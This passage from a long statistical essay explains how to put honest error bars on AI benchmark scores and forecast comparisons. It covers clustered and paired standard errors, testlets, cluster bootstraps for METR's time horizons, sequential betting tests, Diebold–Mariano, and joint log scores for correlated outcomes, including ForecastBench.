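The mixed-effects model and Miller's method differ more when AI models are compared. Mandujano Reyes presents Miller's paired clustered formula as the two-model case of the mixed-effects model, but the mixed-effects equation as written does not account for passages that suit one AI model better than another, whereas Miller's formula does. The equation's cluster and question effects are the same for every AI model, so they cancel when one score is subtracted from another, leaving only noise that the equation treats as independent. To account for such passages, the analyst would have to add a random effect for each combination of cluster and AI model.

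The published example fits this reading. Mandujano Reyes compared six small open models on 1,497 questions from MMLU-Pro, a benchmark with 14 subjects. The mixed-effects model gave a standard error of 0.0130 for a difference between two models, close to the 0.0128 from an ordinary paired test with no clustering. An earlier attempt with a subject effect but no question effect gave 0.0157, because it didn't pair the models' answers by question.

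Six models also make 15 pairs to compare, and some will look different by chance. Five pairs differed significantly in the paired tests, but only three did after a correction for the number of comparisons. In a simulation with four equally good models, uncorrected tests found at least one false difference 19% of the time. Clustered standard errors don't account for the number of comparisons, so a leaderboard needs both clustering and a multiple-comparison correction.

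### Testlets

Exam designers dealt with passages that suit some test-takers better than others long before AI evaluators did. Their scoring models usually assume local independence, meaning that once you know a student's ability, their answer to one question doesn't help predict their answer to another. Questions about a shared passage break this assumption. A student who knows a lot about whales will do better on every question about a whale passage than their general reading ability would predict. In 1987 the psychometricians Howard Wainer and Gerard Kiely proposed treating such a group of questions as a unit, which they called a testlet.

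Ignoring testlets makes an exam look more reliable than it is. Reliability is the share of the variance in students' scores that comes from ability. Suppose an exam has four passages with ten questions each. On any one question, ability accounts for 10% of the variance between students, how well the passage suits the student accounts for another 10%, and luck accounts for the remaining 80%.

Cronbach's alpha, the usual estimate of reliability, is 0.85 if the examiner enters the forty questions as separate items. This is too high because students who do well on one question about the whale passage tend to do well on the others, and alpha counts that consistency as ability. If the examiner enters four passage scores instead, alpha is 0.69, which is the true reliability in this example. The typical error in a student's score is then 43% larger than an alpha of 0.85 implies.

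A passage that is equally hard for everyone doesn't affect the ranking of students or the difference between two AI models. The mixed-effects model above is missing a term for the testlet effect.

### Too few clusters

Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, object that intervals like Miller's are too narrow for small evaluations. Under the central limit theorem (CLT), the average of many independent scores approximately follows a bell curve, but the approximation can fail badly with few scores. For example, if a model answers every question correctly, the estimated standard error is zero, however short the test.

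They tested the intervals on simulated evaluations, where the true accuracy is known. For clustered questions, they drew a model's overall accuracy uniformly from 0 to 1, drew each cluster's accuracy around it, and then simulated right and wrong answers. They used 100 true accuracies and made 200 datasets for each at sizes of 3, 10, 30 and 100 questions, for a total of 80,000. They then measured the coverage of each type of interval, which is how often it contained the true accuracy.

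With 100 independent questions, the ordinary 95% interval contained the true value 92.5% of the time. For clustered questions, Bowyer and colleagues plot this coverage without giving figures and don't state the number of clusters. They report that coverage was too low on small datasets for both the ordinary and the clustered intervals. Of the methods they tried, only a Bayesian one that models the clusters had the right coverage at every size.

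The Bayesian method starts with 10,000 random pairs of guesses, one for the model's overall accuracy and one for how much accuracy varies between clusters. It weights each pair by how probable it makes the observed number of right answers in each cluster. It then redraws from the pairs according to those weights, and the middle 95% of the redrawn accuracies form the interval. This takes a fraction of a second. The method only works for right-or-wrong scores, and the one Bowyer and colleagues give for paired comparisons assumes the questions aren't clustered.

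The test somewhat favoured the Bayesian method, because the simulated data came from the distributions the method assumes. Bowyer and colleagues reran it with other distributions of accuracy, and with accuracy fixed at 50%, 80% and 95%, and coverage stayed close to ideal. But in the fixed-accuracy runs, the strength of the clustering still came from the distribution the method assumes.

The clustering in the simulations was also stronger than in some real benchmarks. Half of the simulated evaluations had an intra-cluster correlation above 0.59, and only about 8% had one as low as MGSM's 0.28. So we can't tell from these results how badly Miller's formula would do on a small version of MGSM.

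As a rough guide to how many clusters are enough, a 95% interval from Miller's formula contains the true value about 85% of the time with five clusters, 90% with ten and 94% with thirty. These figures assume that all clusters are the same size and that their average scores are normally distributed. Coverage falls below 95% partly because the formula measures distances from the sample average, which is always at least as close to the data as the true average is. The usual multiplier of 1.96 also ignores the uncertainty in the standard error.

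The standard fix for both problems is to multiply the variance by k/(k − 1), where k is the number of clusters, and replace 1.96 with a larger number from Student's t distribution, which is 2.78 for five clusters. This restores 95% coverage under the same assumptions, though the intervals can still be unreliable when items are scored right or wrong and the average score is near 0% or 100%.

Miller's formula is safe to use for DROP, which has 588 passages, and MGSM, which has 250 problems. It would not be safe for a thousand questions about five passages, because that is effectively a small evaluation.

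### The cluster bootstrap and METR's time horizons

Miller's formula doesn't apply directly to scores that aren't averages, but a bootstrap can put an error bar on almost any score. It draws a new dataset at random from the old one, with replacement, recalculates the score, and repeats this thousands of times to measure how much the score varies. A cluster bootstrap draws whole clusters so that related questions stay together. *evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026) provides this in a free software package.

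For a plain average over many clusters, the cluster bootstrap and Miller's formula give nearly the same standard error, and Miller considers bootstrapping unnecessary in that case. The bootstrap can also produce an asymmetric interval, which suits scores whose error can be larger in one direction than the other. It doesn't solve the problem of having few clusters, because it only resamples the clusters already in the data.

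The best-known AI evaluation that resamples groups of tasks comes from METR, a nonprofit that measures AI capabilities. METR times human experts on each task, or estimates how long they would need, then fits a curve showing how a model's success rate falls as tasks get longer. The model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. According to METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), the version released that January uses 228 tasks from about 80 families of one to 20 similar tasks.

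METR (2026) weights each task by one over the square root of its family's size, so a family of 16 counts as much as four unrelated tasks. This is a compromise between weighting all tasks equally, which would make the family count as 16, and weighting all families equally, which would make it count as one. The weights that minimise variance would match these weights for a family of 16 if its tasks had a correlation of 0.2, and for a family of four if the correlation were 0.33.

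METR's three-level bootstrap draws families, then tasks within each chosen family, then attempts at each chosen task, and refits the curve to each resample. This probably makes the intervals somewhat too wide. Luck in individual tasks and attempts already contributes to the differences between families, so also redrawing tasks and attempts counts some of that luck twice. Redrawing only whole families, as in Chandrahas's method, would avoid this.

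Even so, most of the width probably reflects real uncertainty. METR considers the choice of tasks the main source of uncertainty, and says that the intervals often extend by a factor of two in each direction. When the suite grew from 170 to 228 tasks, including an increase from 14 to 31 in tasks of eight hours or more, the interval for Claude Opus 4.5 narrowed from 110–1,268 minutes to 170–729 minutes. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, reports that METR's estimate for the stronger Claude Opus 4.6 was about 12 hours, with an interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Few tasks were long enough to test that model properly.

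These intervals can also mislead people comparing models. METR resamples separately for each model, although the models attempt the same tasks, so two intervals can overlap heavily even if one model did better in almost every family. A paired bootstrap would draw the same families for both models and compute the ratio of their horizons.

The weights and resampling described here are those of Time Horizon 1.1, which METR updated on 20 November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The update adds much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

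### Who decides what a cluster is

All these methods require the evaluator to decide which items belong together, and the right choice is often unclear. Grouping MGSM's questions by problem gives 250 clusters. But a model that is weak in Swahili will do worse on all 250 Swahili questions, so the questions also form ten clusters by language. To account for both groupings, the evaluator can add the variance clustered by problem to the variance clustered by language, then subtract the ordinary unclustered variance, which the sum counts twice. The result will be imprecise, however, because there are only ten languages.

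The evaluator needs to cluster by language only if readers want to know about languages in general, not just these ten. The same applies to MMLU-Pro's 14 subjects. Benson and colleagues' 42 symptoms could also be grouped more broadly, since all eight models referred users more often for physical symptoms than for emotional ones.

Narrow clusters usually give smaller error bars, and the people choosing the clusters often have a model to promote. A sensible approach is to fix the clusters before seeing any results, using the broadest grouping that has a plausible common cause and still leaves a few dozen clusters. Grouping SWE-bench Verified by project doesn't meet this standard, because there are only 12 projects and Django supplies a large share of the tasks.

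Evaluators should also publish the score on every item, so that others can try a different grouping. Chandrahas reanalysed the published scores of nine models on MMLU, a benchmark with 14,042 questions, and found that three of the eight gaps between models ranked next to each other were not statistically significant. Only overall accuracies were available, so the analysis had to treat the questions as independent. Chandrahas calls three an upper bound because pairing the models' answers would make the significance test more sensitive, but accounting for clustering could make the gaps less certain and raise the number above three.

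### When something links every cluster

As with a single election, the evaluator can't detect from the scores an error that affects every cluster equally. If the evaluator puts all the questions into one cluster, the scores' differences from the average add up to zero, so the clustered standard error is zero.

Whether a skill that every cluster requires biases the score depends on what the score is meant to measure. Many DROP questions involve counting or arithmetic, so a model that is bad at arithmetic will do badly across passages. Its low score accurately reflects how well it answers questions like DROP's. But if the reader takes the score as a measure of reading, the weakness in arithmetic biases it, and adding more DROP passages won't remove the bias.

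Sometimes only some of the clusters depend on the same skill. METR found that leaving out its publicly available tasks reduced Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon from about 12 hours to just over seven. Almost all of the drop came from five tasks in RE-Bench, a set of AI research problems in which the model has to optimise something. METR notes that Opus 4.6 seems particularly good at this type of task. Judging by their names, the five tasks are each in a separate family, so the bootstrap treats the model's success on each as independent evidence.

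Measurement errors can also affect every cluster. METR's time horizons depend on how long the tasks take humans, but METR had measured times for only five of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for uncertainty in the human times and found that the intervals widened by only 14%. But a systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people's times would raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3.

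Another shared assumption, built into METR's curve, is that each tenfold increase in the time a task takes humans adds the same amount of difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-estimated the horizons without that assumption and found that difficulty for AI models hardly changes between two-minute and 30-minute tasks. Going from a three-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours.

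To find errors like these, evaluators have to change the shared condition and run the test again. METR did this when it moved to new testing software. On the same tasks, the estimated horizon of Claude Sonnet 4.5 rose from 122 to 164 minutes, while the estimate for OpenAI's o3 fell from 94 to 78. Some of the change was random variation between runs, but o3's average score was significantly higher with the old software.

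## When forecasts are made one after another

Clustered standard errors depend on the assumption that there are many clusters that don't affect one another. An analyst doesn't need that assumption if forecasters answer one question at a time and learn each result before answering the next. The statistician Philip Dawid built a general approach on such sequences in *Present Position and Potential Developments* (1984). He called it "prequential", which is short for "predictive sequential", according to his tutorial *Prequential Analysis*. The analyst compares each forecast with the outcome that followed and ignores what the forecaster would have said if earlier events had gone differently.

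### Why the surprises average zero

Suppose a team wins 70% of its games after a win and 30% after a loss, so that consecutive results have a correlation of 0.4. Forecaster A says 50% before every game, while forecaster B says 70% after a win and 30% after a loss. After a win, B's Brier score is 0.16 better than A's if the team wins again and 0.24 worse if it loses. B's expected advantage is 0.7 × 0.16 − 0.3 × 0.24 = 0.04, and it is the same after a loss.

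The surprise in a round is the actual score difference minus the expected one. Here it is +0.12 with 70% probability and −0.28 with 30% probability, so it averages zero. This is true before every game, whatever the earlier results were.

The same holds in general. Let d_t be the score difference in round t, and E[d_t | past] its average given everything that happened before. The surprise is

u_t = d_t − E[d_t | past].

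Once the past is fixed, both forecasts are fixed too, and only the outcome is random. The surprise then averages zero by definition. A surprise u_s from an earlier round is already a known number, so

E[u_s u_t | past] = u_s × E[u_t | past] = 0.

Any two surprises therefore have zero covariance, so the variance of the total is the sum of the individual variances, as it would be for independent items. A running total of this kind is a martingale.

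The argument doesn't require independent outcomes or stable probabilities. *Comparing Sequential Forecasters* (Choe and Ramdas, 2021) describes forecasting as a game in which a player called Reality sets the probability of each event. Reality may see both forecasts before setting the probability, and the surprises still average zero.

When forecasts are made one after another, a common cause can surprise everyone only once. If forecasters answer a question every week and an election falls in week 20, its result is a surprise that week but part of the past from week 21 on. Choe and Ramdas also count hidden causes, such as an injury that a team conceals all season, as part of the past, even if the forecasters don't know about them. A hidden cause therefore changes the expected advantage in each round but leaves the average surprise at zero.

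### A test and an interval

Françoise Seillier-Moiseiwitsch and Dawid used this argument in 1993 to test whether a forecaster's probabilities could be correct. In the notation of Lai and colleagues, the test statistic is

Σ ξᵢ(yᵢ − πᵢ) / √[Σ ξᵢ² πᵢ(1 − πᵢ)],

where πᵢ is the forecast, yᵢ is the outcome and ξᵢ is a weight that the analyst chooses before the outcome is known. If the forecasts are correct, the statistic approximately follows a standard bell curve over a long sequence. Suppose a forecaster gives each of 100 events a 70% chance, and 58 of them happen. With equal weights, the statistic is (58 − 70)/√21 = −2.6, which is significant at the 5% level.

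The analyst can also base the weights on a rival's forecasts. The statistic then grows if outcomes tend to differ from the forecaster's forecasts in the direction of the rival's. The rival must have no more information than the forecaster, because otherwise the forecaster could fail the test despite perfectly using the information they had.

In most tournaments all the forecasters are imperfect, and Lai and colleagues provide a confidence interval for comparing them. For the Brier score, the variance of one surprise is 4(p − q)²π(1 − π), where p and q are the two forecasts and π is the true probability. π is unknown, but π(1 − π) is at most 1/4, so the variance is at most (p − q)². A cautious 95% interval therefore extends 1.96 × g/√n either side of the average score difference, where g is the root-mean-square gap between the forecasts. A and B always differ by 20 percentage points, so after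 96 games the interval extends 0.04 either side, equal to B's expected advantage.

*Evaluating real-time probabilistic forecasts with application to National Basketball Association outcome prediction* (2020) lists two main conditions for this interval. The surprises must average zero given the past, and their average variance must settle at a positive constant. The second can fail if the forecasters gradually come to agree, because the variance then shrinks towards zero.

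### Checking the scores more than once

Lai and colleagues' interval is valid for a number of rounds fixed in advance, but people check leaderboards repeatedly. In *Valid sequential inference on probability forecast performance*, Henzi and Ziegel (2021) simulated 600 rounds between two equally good forecasters. An analyst who also tested after 150, 300 and 450 rounds, and stopped at the first significant result, found a false difference 12% of the time instead of 5%. *Sequentially valid tests for forecast calibration* (Arnold, Henzi and Ziegel, 2021) addresses the same problem in calibration tests, with a method similar to Henzi and Ziegel's.

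Henzi and Ziegel's solution is a betting game. Suppose someone claims that A is at least as good as B, and a sceptic with a capital of 1 bets against the claim. Under the Brier score, B's forecast has the better expected score exactly when the true probability is on B's side of the midpoint, m, between the two forecasts. The sceptic picks a probability, q, between m and B's forecast. The sceptic's capital is then multiplied by q/m if the event happens and by (1 − q)/(1 − m) if it doesn't.

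In this example the sceptic always picks the probability halfway between the midpoint and B's forecast:

| Round | A | B | Midpoint | Sceptic | Event happens? | Multiplier | Capital |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 80% | 60% | 70% | Yes | 0.70/0.60 = 1.17 | 1.17 |
| 2 | 50% | 20% | 35% | 27.5% | No | 0.725/0.65 = 1.12 | 1.30 |
| 3 | 70% | 90% | 80% | 85% | No | 0.15/0.20 = 0.75 | 0.98 |
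| 4 | 30% | 70% | 50% | 60% | Yes | 0.60/0.50 = 1.20 | 1.17 |

If the claim is true, the probability in round 1 is at most 60%, so the sceptic's expected capital after that round is at most 1 (0.6 × 1.17 + 0.4 × 0.75 ≈ 1). Later rounds can't raise the expected capital either, so it stays at or below 1 however the sceptic chooses bets or decides when to stop. The chance of ever reaching 20 is therefore at most 1 in 20, since otherwise a sceptic who stopped at 20 would average more than 1. This means the analyst can check after every round and reject the claim at the 5% level as soon as the capital reaches 20.

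A capital of 1.17 is almost no evidence. If every round had the same forecasts as round 1 and B's 80% was correct, the sceptic would typically need about 46 rounds to reach a capital of 20.

Rejecting the claim that A is at least as good in every round is evidence only that A is worse in at least one round. Choe and Ramdas give the example of a forecaster who is slightly better on Sundays and much worse on all other days. A powerful test would reject the claim that this forecaster is never better, which could easily mislead a reader about who is better overall.

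Choe and Ramdas therefore test the average advantage instead, which can give very different results. In Brussels, one rain-forecasting model beat a simplified version of itself by only 0.001 in average Brier score. A sceptic betting against the claim that the simplified version was at least as good every day ended with more than 100. The equivalent figure for the average was 1.08.

Choe and Ramdas also provide a confidence sequence, a series of intervals with one after each round. With 95% probability, every interval contains the true average advantage up to its round. The method needs scores with a fixed range, so it works for the Brier score but not directly for the log score. By their formula for the simplest case, the intervals are at least 1.55 times as wide as ordinary 95% intervals, so the analyst needs about 2.4 times as many rounds for the same precision.

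The method showed that Las Vegas betting odds beat the forecasts of the website FiveThirtyEight over 25,165 Major League Baseball games from 2010 to 2019. The average Brier advantage was between 0.0006 and 0.0027, so small that the interval took roughly 10,000 games to exclude zero.

### What the guarantee covers

Choe and Ramdas estimate the same quantity as Lai and colleagues:

(1/n) × Σ E[d_t | past].

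This is the average expected advantage over the rounds that took place, not over other periods that might have occurred.

If a lasting common cause favors one forecaster, its effect therefore counts as part of that forecaster's advantage. Suppose an optimist and a pessimist answer monthly questions about the economy during a five-year boom. The optimist has an expected advantage almost every month, so the interval for the average advantage eventually excludes zero. That result is correct, because the optimist's probabilities were better in those years, but it is weak evidence of who would do better in a recession.

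The advantage can shift from one forecaster to the other during the sequence. Choe and Ramdas simulated 10,000 rounds in which one forecaster was better between rounds 2,000 and 6,000 and the other was better afterwards. Their intervals remained valid because they estimate the average score difference so far. They are not predictions of the next round.

### Forecasts that overlap

The covariance argument works only if forecasters know each earlier surprise before they make the next forecast. If they answer two questions before either resolves, one event can surprise them on both, so the covariance can be nonzero. The hundred policy questions are an extreme case, because forecasters answer all of them before the election.

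A regular series can have the same problem. If forecasters answer a new question every week and each question resolves four weeks later, four questions are open at any time, and one piece of news can affect all four. The baseball analysis isn't strictly sequential either, since many games take place on the same evening. It treats them as separate rounds, which is reasonable only if those games have little effect on one another.

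Forecasters who answer every question at once can't learn from their mistakes as they go. Dawid's 1982 paper *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* considers a forecaster who gives medians for a very large number of quantities, such as the height of the Eiffel Tower and the freezing point of mercury, and regards them as independent. The forecaster then learns that 80% of the true values are above the medians, which was practically impossible according to the forecaster's own probabilities. A general tendency to guess low would explain this result. With feedback after each answer, the forecaster could have noticed the tendency early and corrected it.

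Lai and colleagues can still include long-range forecasts, because they compare each one with the event's probability just before it resolves. Their interval remains valid if the events resolve one after another, but it can favour a forecast that was wrong when it was made. For example, it favours 70% over 60% on the policy questions if the governing party wins. To reward good use of the information available at the time, the analyst has to condition on what was known on the forecast date, and the surprises in overlapping forecasts are then correlated.

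### The Diebold–Mariano test

Economists often deal with this correlation by estimating it. The test that Francis Diebold and Roberto Mariano published in 1995 divides the average score difference by a standard error that includes the covariances between rounds:

SE² = (1/n) × [γ₀ + 2(γ₁ + γ₂ + γ₃ + …)].

Here γ₀ is the variance of the score difference, and γ_k is the covariance between score differences k rounds apart. The sum in brackets is the long-run variance. Covariances between distant rounds are hard to estimate, so analysts usually give them less weight and ignore those beyond some distance.

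The formula has a simple approximation. Suppose neighbouring score differences have a correlation of r, those two rounds apart have a correlation of r², those three apart r³, and so on. The long-run variance is then

γ₀ × (1 + 2r + 2r² + 2r³ + …) = γ₀ × (1 + r)/(1 − r),

and the effective sample size is n(1 − r)/(1 + r). With r = 0.5, 90 daily scores count as 30 independent ones. With r = 0.9, they count as fewer than five.

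This approximation depends heavily on how quickly the correlation fades. If neighbouring days have a correlation of 0.5 and all other pairs have none, the 90 scores count as about 45 independent scores. If every pair has a correlation of 0.5, because one cause affects the whole period, they count as about two. An analyst who calculates only the correlation between neighbouring days can't tell these cases apart.

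The test also assumes that the score differences are stationary, meaning that their average and covariances don't change over time. This assumption lets it estimate a long-run advantage, which the martingale methods don't estimate. If the data cover several booms and recessions, the optimist's gains and losses appear as covariance between neighbouring months and widen the interval. With only one boom, the optimist's advantage looks permanent, because the effect of a single boom or election can't be detected from the scores alone. Henzi and Ziegel warn that the choice of variance estimator can dramatically affect whether such tests are valid.

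### Splitting overlapping forecasts into separate sequences

Henzi and Ziegel extend the betting method to overlapping forecasts without estimating any correlation. If each question resolves three rounds after the forecast, the analyst splits the rounds into three sequences by taking every third round, so the first sequence contains rounds 1, 4, 7 and so on. Within each sequence, every result is known before the next forecast. The sceptic starts each sequence with a capital of 1, and the analyst averages the three final amounts. The average is valid evidence no matter how the sequences are correlated.

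The method loses a lot of power because winnings from one sequence can't be bet in another. Suppose the sceptic would turn 1 into 1,000 over 90 rounds if every question resolved immediately. With three sequences of 30 rounds, the same growth rate turns 1 into only 10 in each, so the average is 10, which isn't enough to reject the claim. An analyst who wants to stop early must also wait for the open bets to settle or assume they all lose.

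Testing the average advantage is harder still, because one forecaster can be worse on average overall but better in some of the sequences. Choe and Ramdas therefore use the lowest of the sequences' final amounts instead of their mean, which makes a real advantage harder to detect. In rain forecasts for Frankfurt, the full model's Brier score was better than the simplified version's by 0.003 one day ahead and by 0.005 three days ahead. Henzi and Ziegel's Diebold–Mariano tests gave p-values below 0.0001 in both cases. Choe and Ramdas's measure of evidence was above 100 for the one-day forecasts but only 0.84 for the three-day forecasts, even though the advantage was larger at three days.

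Choe and Ramdas can recover some of that power by testing the stronger claim that the full model isn't better on average in any of the three sequences. The evidence against this claim was above 100 even for three-day forecasts. But rejecting it only shows that the full model was better in at least one sequence. They leave a tight confidence sequence for overlapping forecasts as an open problem.

Splitting doesn't help with one large batch, because every question then needs its own sequence. Suppose a sceptic bets against the claim that the forecaster who said 60% on the policy questions is at least as good as the one who said 70%. The midpoint of the two forecasts is 65%, so a sceptic who starts each question with 1 unit and bets it all on yes ends with at most 1/0.65 = 1.54 units. The average across questions therefore can't exceed 1.54, however many questions the organiser adds.

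### Staggering the questions

An organiser can avoid much of this difficulty by spreading out the questions. Suppose a tournament has 120 questions over a year, and the score differences on any two questions open at the same time have a correlation of 0.2. If forecasters answer all the questions in January and they resolve in December, the full set gives as much information as 4.8 independent questions. If the organiser instead asks ten questions at the start of each month and they all resolve by the end of that month, each set is equivalent to 3.6 independent questions. The year's total is then about 43, provided no common cause carries over from one month to the next.

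The analyst can treat each month's average as one round, so the ten questions within a month can be correlated in any way. If a cause lasts longer than a month, the martingale methods still give a valid answer about that year. Twelve rounds are too few to rely on a normal approximation, so weekly rounds would be better. ForecastBench, an AI forecasting benchmark, collects each set of forecasts on a single date, so each set provides only one round.

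Forecasters who are good at predicting the next month may not be good at predicting the next year, so short questions may not measure long-range skill. Yearly questions provide only one non-overlapping round a year, and asking them every month gives twelve overlapping sequences that each still gain only one round a year. An organiser who cares about long-range forecasts could add intermediate questions, such as whether a bill has passed committee by March as well as whether it is law by December. The intermediate results give the forecasters feedback and the analyst more rounds, but they are evidence about long-range skill only to the extent that the same forecasters do well on both the intermediate and the long-range questions.

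## Scoring a forecast of several yes-or-no outcomes together

Organisers who stagger the questions or widen the error bars are treating correlation as a nuisance. They can also make it part of the forecast, by asking for the probabilities of combinations of outcomes and scoring those.

Take two events that each have a 50% chance and turn out the same way 90% of the time, such as rain in two neighbouring towns. One forecaster knows about the link and another treats the events as independent. Both say 50% for each event, so both get a Brier score of 0.25 on each one, whatever happens. Their probabilities for the four combinations are very different, though:

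| What happens | Knows the link | Log score | Assumes independence | Log score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both events | 45% | 0.80 | 25% | 1.39 |
| Only the first | 5% | 3.00 | 25% | 1.39 |
| Only the second | 5% | 3.00 | 25% | 1.39 |
| Neither | 45% | 0.80 | 25% | 1.39 |

The joint log score is minus the logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to the combination that happened. It is strictly proper because it is the ordinary log score for a single question with four possible answers. The forecaster who knows the link averages 1.018 and the other averages 1.386. The gap of 0.368 is the mutual information between the events, which is how much learning the result of one event improves the log score on the other, on average. Mutual information is zero only if the events are independent.

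The forecaster who ignores the link still scores better on the 10% of pairs where the events disagree. A test at the 5% level needs about 25 independent pairs to have an 80% chance of detecting the gap in expected score. Weaker links are much harder to detect, because the gap is roughly proportional to the square of the correlation. If the events agree only 60% of the time, their correlation is 0.2, the gap is 0.020, and the test needs about 760 pairs.

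### The chain rule

The probability of a combination is the probability of the first outcome, times the probability of the second given the first, and so on. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

−ln P(y₁, …, yₙ) = −ln P(y₁) − ln P(y₂ | y₁) − … − ln P(yₙ | y₁, …, yₙ₋₁).

This is the chain rule, which makes a joint forecast equivalent to a series of conditional ones. In the example, both forecasters score 0.693 on the first event. On the second, the forecaster who knows the link says 90% or 10%, depending on the first result, and scores 0.325 on average. The other says 50% again and scores another 0.693. Reordering the events can change the separate terms but not the total.

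When forecasters answer questions one at a time and learn each result before the next question, their ordinary log scores add up to a joint log score. A forecaster who gives a team a 70% chance of winning after a win and 30% after a loss is in effect making a joint forecast of the whole season. When forecasters answer all the questions at once, the organiser has to ask explicitly how the outcomes depend on each other.

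### A shared cause counts once

The joint log score separates the two people who both gave each of the hundred policies a 60% chance. The one who recognised that the policies depend on the election has an expected score of 37.1, against 67.3 for the one who treated them as independent (lower is better). The first person scores better whether the party wins and 90 policies come into force (33.0 against 55.1) or it loses and 15 do (43.2 against 85.5).

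The joint score also stops the election from dominating the comparison. Suppose a third forecaster agrees about how the policies depend on the election but gives the party an 80% chance of winning instead of 60%, which makes the marginal forecast for each policy 75%. If the organiser adds up a hundred ordinary log scores, the third forecaster beats the first by 15.4 when the party wins and trails by 36.6 when it loses. Under the joint log score, the third forecaster leads by 0.29 or trails by 0.69, the same as on a single question about the election.

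The chain rule explains why. Once the first few policies are decided, it is clear who won, and both forecasters give the same conditional probabilities for the rest. Their disagreement about the election therefore affects only the first few terms, whereas with marginal forecasts it counts again on every policy.

But the hundred outcomes are still only one draw from the joint distribution. One draw can discredit a forecast that gave it almost no chance, as the independent forecast did, but it can't establish whether 60% or 80% was the better probability for the election. It also provides no evidence about how likely the policies were under the election result that didn't happen. If the party wins, a forecaster who would have given each policy a 50% chance after a loss gets practically the same joint score as one who would have said 15%.

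A joint score also measures how well a forecaster judges the dependence between outcomes, but it doesn't add any elections to the sample. To estimate that skill, an organiser needs joint forecasts for many unrelated clusters, and each cluster's joint score counts as one item when calculating the standard error.

### Too many combinations

Each extra event doubles the number of combinations, so n events have 2ⁿ. Ten events have 1,024 combinations, and the hundred policies have about 10³⁰. The chain rule doesn't reduce the work by itself, because a full set of conditional forecasts still needs 2ⁿ − 1 probabilities. The forecaster therefore has to make simplifying assumptions. In the policy example, three numbers are enough (60%, 90% and 15%), but only because every policy has the same probabilities and depends on nothing except the election.

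With so many combinations, some will get very small probabilities, and one of them can dominate the log score. A forecaster might know that the two events in the first example are linked but exaggerate the link, giving each kind of disagreement a probability of 0.01% instead of 5%. When the events agree, the forecaster scores 0.69, slightly better than the correct forecast's 0.80. When they disagree, the forecaster scores 9.21. The average is 1.55, worse than the 1.386 of someone who ignored the link.

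A joint Brier score penalizes bad forecasts less severely. It adds up the squared errors over all the combinations and never exceeds 2. The correct forecast averages 0.59, the exaggerated one 0.60 and the independent one 0.75. But this score becomes useless with many events. Each of the 10³⁰ policy combinations has a tiny probability under any sensible forecast, so the informed forecaster and the one who assumed independence would both score almost exactly 1. The log score still separates them because it depends on the ratio of their probabilities rather than the difference.

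### Ways to ask about dependence

Organisers rarely need every combination. There are several cheaper ways to learn what forecasters think about dependence, and they capture different parts of it.

In a **conditional question**, forecasters estimate how likely one event is if another happens. For two events, three numbers determine the joint forecast: the chance of the first, the chance of the second if the first happens, and the chance of the second if it doesn't. The organiser usually cancels a conditional question if its condition isn't met, so a forecast that depends on a 2% event will be scored only one time in fifty. Conditional questions about the election also don't capture anything else that links the policies, such as control of the legislature. A conditional probability isn't a causal effect, since a policy may be more likely after the party wins because the same public mood favours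 both.

**Pairwise combinations** give the organiser the correlation between any two events. A hundred events have 4,950 pairs, which is still many questions but far fewer than 10³⁰. Pairs can't reveal patterns that involve three or more events. Suppose three events each have a 50% chance and an even number of them always happens. Any two of them are independent, so the answers about pairs are the same as for three unrelated events. But the chance of all three happening is zero instead of one in eight. The answers about different pairs may also contradict one another. For example, a forecaster can't coherently give every pair among three events a 90% chance of having different outcomes, because at least two of the three outcomes must match.

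With a **small set of scenarios**, the forecaster gives a probability to each scenario and then a probability for every event within it. The scenarios must cover every possibility without overlapping, for example that the party wins with a majority in the legislature, wins without one, or loses. With three scenarios and a hundred policies, the forecast takes about 300 numbers and describes any dependence that comes from the scenarios. To calculate a joint score, the organiser normally has to assume that the events are independent within each scenario. If they aren't, the joint forecast will be too confident about how many policies come into force.

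A forecaster with a computer model can submit **simulated draws**, for example 1,000 complete sets of outcomes. Draws can represent any pattern of dependence, but not rare combinations. A thousand draws of twenty events cover at most 1,000 of the million or so combinations, so the one that happens may not be among them, and the joint log score would then be infinite. The organiser can smooth the probabilities, or score something simpler, such as how many of the events happened. (For forecasts of numbers, the energy and variogram scores work directly from draws.)

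**Combinatorial prediction markets** let people bet on combinations of events and on conditional events, while an automated market maker keeps the prices consistent. In 2002, Robin Hanson proposed a version that pays traders by the log score. If a trader changes a combination's probability from p to p′ and that combination happens, the trader earns ln p′ − ln p, multiplied by a fixed stake. Suppose the market starts at 25% for each combination of the two linked events. With a stake of 1, a trader who moves the prices to their correct values earns 0.588 when the events agree and loses 1.609 when they don't. The expected profit is 0.368, which again equals the mutual information.

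Prices in such a market reflect traders' collective beliefs only about the combinations they trade. Prices for other combinations mostly reflect the designer's initial assumptions, often that the events are independent. Calculating exact prices also becomes intractable with many linked events, unless the designer restricts which bets are allowed.

### ForecastBench's combination questions

In the original version of *ForecastBench* (Karger, Chen and colleagues, 2024), half of the 1,000 questions in each round were combination questions. Each one paired two ordinary questions from the same source, such as whether the temperature would rise at each of two French weather stations. Language models had to give the probability of both events, of each one without the other, and of neither.

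The benchmark used the Brier score on each of the four combinations. This is a reasonable way to score dependence because, in the two-event example, the forecaster who knows the link would average 0.148 per combination, against 0.188 for the one who assumes independence.

The human forecasters never answered the combination questions, so Karger and colleagues multiplied their separate forecasts, as if the two events were independent. Even so, people did much better than the models. On ordinary questions, superforecasters (people with an outstanding forecasting record) scored 0.096 and the best model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored 0.122. When the combination questions were added, the superforecasters' score improved to 0.076, while the best model score, now GPT-4o's, worsened to 0.130.

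Scores should improve when combination questions are added, because most combinations are unlikely. Someone with no information can say 25% to all four and score 0.188, compared with 0.25 for saying 50% to an ordinary question. The published averages mix the two types, but the number of forecasts of each type allows us to separate them. For questions generated from databases, the approximate scores are:

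| Forecaster | Ordinary questions | Combination questions |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters (multiplied) | 0.118 | 0.082 |
| General public (multiplied) | 0.153 | 0.108 |
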